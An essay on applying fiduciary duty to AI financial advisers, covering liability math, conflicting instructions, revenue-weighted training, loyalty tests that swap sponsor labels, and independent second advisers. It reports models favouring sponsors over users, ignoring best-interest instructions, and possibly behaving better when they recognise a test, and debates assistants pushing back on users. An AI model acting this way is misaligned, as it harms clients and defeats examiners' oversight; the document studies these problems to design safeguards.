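Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that fiduciary duty can work for AI as it does for people. A human adviser who breaches it may face a penalty, a lawsuit or prison, but Lo told CNBC that AI models cannot suffer consequences to the same degree. He thinks the duty to act in the client's best interest "has no teeth" without accountability, as Woods (2026) reports in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*.

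Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot be a fiduciary with the usual reply, that the duty falls on the company. Balkin had already called it a fallacy to imagine a little person inside a program whom the law could address. The Schwab case supports them, since the firm paid.

Liability deters a firm only if it expects breaches to cost more than they earn. If a biased design earns a firm $G$, and the firm has to pay $F$ when somebody discovers the bias, which happens with probability $p$, then the bias is unprofitable if

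$$pF > G$$

Schwab's 187 million dollar payment included about 52 million in returned gains and interest. If the practice had earned roughly 52 million, a firm facing the same payment would lose money on average whenever its chance of being caught was above 28 per cent. If the chance were only 5 per cent, the payment would have to exceed 1 billion dollars to make the practice unprofitable on average. But a small firm with 10 million dollars cannot lose more than that, whatever a court orders. Regulators could require such firms to carry insurance.

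The main threat to the duty is therefore a bias that nobody can find, which punishing the software would not fix. Lo is still right that something is lost when software replaces a human adviser. An employee may refuse to mislead a client because he feels ashamed or fears losing his licence, and he may report his employer. Most of the models in the flight-booking tests followed the instruction to favour sponsors at least half the time. A law could replace part of the human adviser's personal risk by making a named executive responsible for the system, as British rules already do for many activities in financial firms, but it would be harder to replace the employees who might have objected.

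Lo plans to build a model that is a true fiduciary and give it to the public for free. He wants to train it on US laws, regulations and court cases about financial ethics, which he calls "a fossil record" of how people have exploited investors. This training could teach a model to recognise known abuses, and it may work better than the added best-interest instruction that some models ignored. But a superhuman adviser could find ways to exploit clients that are not in this record because no court has seen them. Clients who ran the free model on their own computers might also have no firm to sue.

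### Whose instructions prevail

An AI adviser may receive conflicting instructions from its developer, the firm that offers it and the client. Under a duty of loyalty, the firm could limit what the adviser does but could not direct it to act against the client. A bank could limit its assistant to the bank's own funds if it told clients so. It could not tell the assistant to hide that cheaper funds exist elsewhere, or to answer "no" when a client asks whether she could pay less. The firm would also have to delete any disloyal instruction, because adding a loyal instruction did not reliably override a disloyal one in the flight-booking tests.

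The client's own instructions come next, but an adviser who only obeyed them would have been useless to the steelworkers who wanted to leave their pension scheme. Erickson would let a system refuse only extreme requests and have it otherwise provide the information with a warning. That seems right for most decisions about money, since the client has to live with the result and may have her own reasons.

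Lange takes a stricter view of changes that a developer makes for the user's own good. In one example, a developer announces that its assistant will push back on requests more often because the developer believes this is better for users, even though it expects to lose business. Lange considers this a breach of good faith if users never authorised the developer to decide how they should use the assistant. This standard protects people from a developer that imposes its own values, but it goes too far for advisers, because someone who asks for advice has authorised disagreement. If clients could switch off the pushback, those who most needed a warning might be the first to do so.

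### Training objectives and the choice between versions

Lange distinguishes training signals by what they measure. Developers may train on signals that track real benefit to users. User satisfaction is an imperfect substitute for benefit. Relying on it is at first a question of competence, but becomes disloyal if the developer knowingly leaves its failures uncorrected to keep people engaged. Engagement metrics tied to retaining customers or earning money from them create a direct conflict of interest.

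Even a small reward for revenue can decide close cases. Suppose that a developer trains a system to maximise

$$B + \lambda R$$

where $B$ is the benefit to the client, $R$ is the revenue for the firm and $\lambda$ is the weight on revenue. One fund is worth 40 dollars more to the client than another, but the second earns the firm 500 dollars more. With a weight of 0.1, the extra revenue counts for 50 dollars, so the system learns to recommend the worse fund. The weight has to be zero, because an adviser that compares many similar products will constantly meet cases in which the client's loss is small and the firm's gain is large.

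A firm that doesn't reward an assistant for revenue during training can still select for revenue afterward. For example, it could build ten versions, offer each to a sample of clients, and keep the one that sells most. An auditor who read only the training records would find nothing wrong. A rule about objectives therefore has to cover how the firm chooses between versions as well as how it trains them.

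### Records of conversations and decisions

Logs of prompts, answers and model versions would let an examiner reconstruct a conversation, but not learn why the firm designed the system as it did, which was what mattered in the Schwab case. Lange would also require developers to record the basis for decisions that affect users and the reasons for each revision.

Under the SEC's current rule, investment advisers keep required records for five years. Law360 notes that an adviser may also want to keep prompts and earlier drafts, and to keep more of them where a mistake would do more harm. In May 2026 two trade associations urged the SEC to modernise the rule, partly because AI produces much more data. Storing the records would cost little compared with the loss of a client's pension, but they would contain clients' most private financial conversations, so the firm would have to protect them for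 as long as it kept them.

A firm that has to record its analyses might decide not to analyse anything. Schwab would have been harder to charge if it had never studied the effect of the cash. Lange's duty of care removes this advantage, because a developer already breaches it by choosing not to look for a harm it could have discovered. If the developer claims that looking would cost too much, outside reviewers with access to its data and cost estimates must be able to test the claim and publish what they find.

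### Tests that change only the sponsor

An examiner can test an AI adviser's loyalty by giving it the same invented clients and the same two nearly identical funds in every run. The examiner names the first fund's manager as the sponsor in half the runs and the second fund's manager in the other half. A loyal adviser would recommend each fund as often in one half as in the other.

This test would detect a response to the sponsor's label but could miss a preference for a particular brand that the developer had trained into the system. To find that, the examiner would swap the funds' names while keeping each fund's cost, risk and holdings the same. If the recommendation followed the name, the system would be biased even if nobody had told it to favour a brand. This result would need an explanation, because a fund manager's reputation can be a legitimate reason to prefer its funds. There would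 hardly be an innocent explanation for a response to the sponsor's label.

If a system recommends a fund about half the time, an examiner needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2}{d^2}$$

invented clients in each half for a difference of $d$ to reach two standard errors. A difference of 2 percentage points takes 5,000 clients in each half, and about twice as many for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Mullainathan and colleagues sent actors to fewer than 300 meetings with human advisers. Split into two equal groups, that number would reveal only differences above about 12 points. Loyalty is therefore easier to test in an AI adviser than in a human one, and the examiner does not have to know which fund is better.

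The firm should run these tests before it offers a system to clients, and a broker that buys a system can run them without seeing the developer's training data. But a firm that picks and pays its outside tester can find a lenient one. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported that emissions were just below the legal limit when they were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Advice is harder to measure than smoke, but auditors chosen and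 paid by the firm would have the same incentive to report favorable results.

A regulator could likewise assign testers to AI advisers and pay the testers from a levy on the industry. The testers would need to use ordinary accounts at unpredictable times, since a capable system might recognise an obvious test and behave better during it.

### A second adviser who works only for the client

A second adviser could give a client a reason to refuse that the first did not give. British employment law already relies on this idea. An employee who signs away most employment claims is generally bound only if an adviser independent of the employer has explained the agreement and its effect.

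A second AI adviser could help even if it knew less than the first. It could look up fees and payments, ask what happens if the client does nothing, and point out when a decision cannot be reversed. It should collect the facts from the client and form its own view before it sees the first adviser's recommendation, because a persuasive argument could mislead an AI as well as a person.

The benefit of consulting a second adviser disappears if the same company pays both. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two fully informed experts who advise one after the other. When both experts are biased in the same direction, the client gains nothing by consulting the second. For example, if both earn more when she buys more shares, the second has no reason to correct the first one's exaggeration. When they are biased in opposite directions, consulting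 both always helps. Most British Steel advisers earned a fee only if the member transferred, so they were biased in the same direction.

It can be hard to spot when the same payments influence more than one AI system. Two assistants from unrelated companies might look up funds through the same tool, whose operator sells places in its rankings.

Two AI advisers from the same developer may share instructions and training objectives, and the developer may prefer that they not contradict each other. A client seeking a second opinion could consult two such advisers by accident, because many apps with different names run on the same underlying model. Firms should therefore have to disclose which model their adviser uses. Even when no adviser is disloyal, a second opinion from a different developer's adviser can repeat the first one's mistakes if both learned from much the same writing. AI models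 used to judge an adviser's care have the same weakness.

Suppose 50 of an adviser's 1,000 recommendations are bad. An independent second adviser catches 30 of them but also objects to 95 of the 950 good ones. About one objection in four is correct, so an objection is a good reason to stop and check. If the second adviser shares most of the first one's blind spots, it might catch only 5 of the 50 and still object to the same 95 good recommendations. Only one objection in 20 would be correct, and clients would soon learn to ignore them. They might also be more confident about the other 45 bad recommendations, because two advisers had approved them.

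When the advisers disagree, the client should not have to decide which one argues better. For a decision she cannot undo, such as giving up a guaranteed pension, a rule could delay the transaction and send the dispute to a person or institution that neither adviser's company pays. This would hold up some good decisions, including most of the 95 in the example, so it would make sense only where going ahead by mistake would do far more harm than going ahead late.

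The client could pay for the second adviser through a fixed subscription, so that it would have no financial interest in what she buys. People with little money would be the least likely to pay, so a levy on firms that sell financial products could fund the service instead, as long as the firms had no say in which adviser the client used and the payment did not depend on whether she bought the product.
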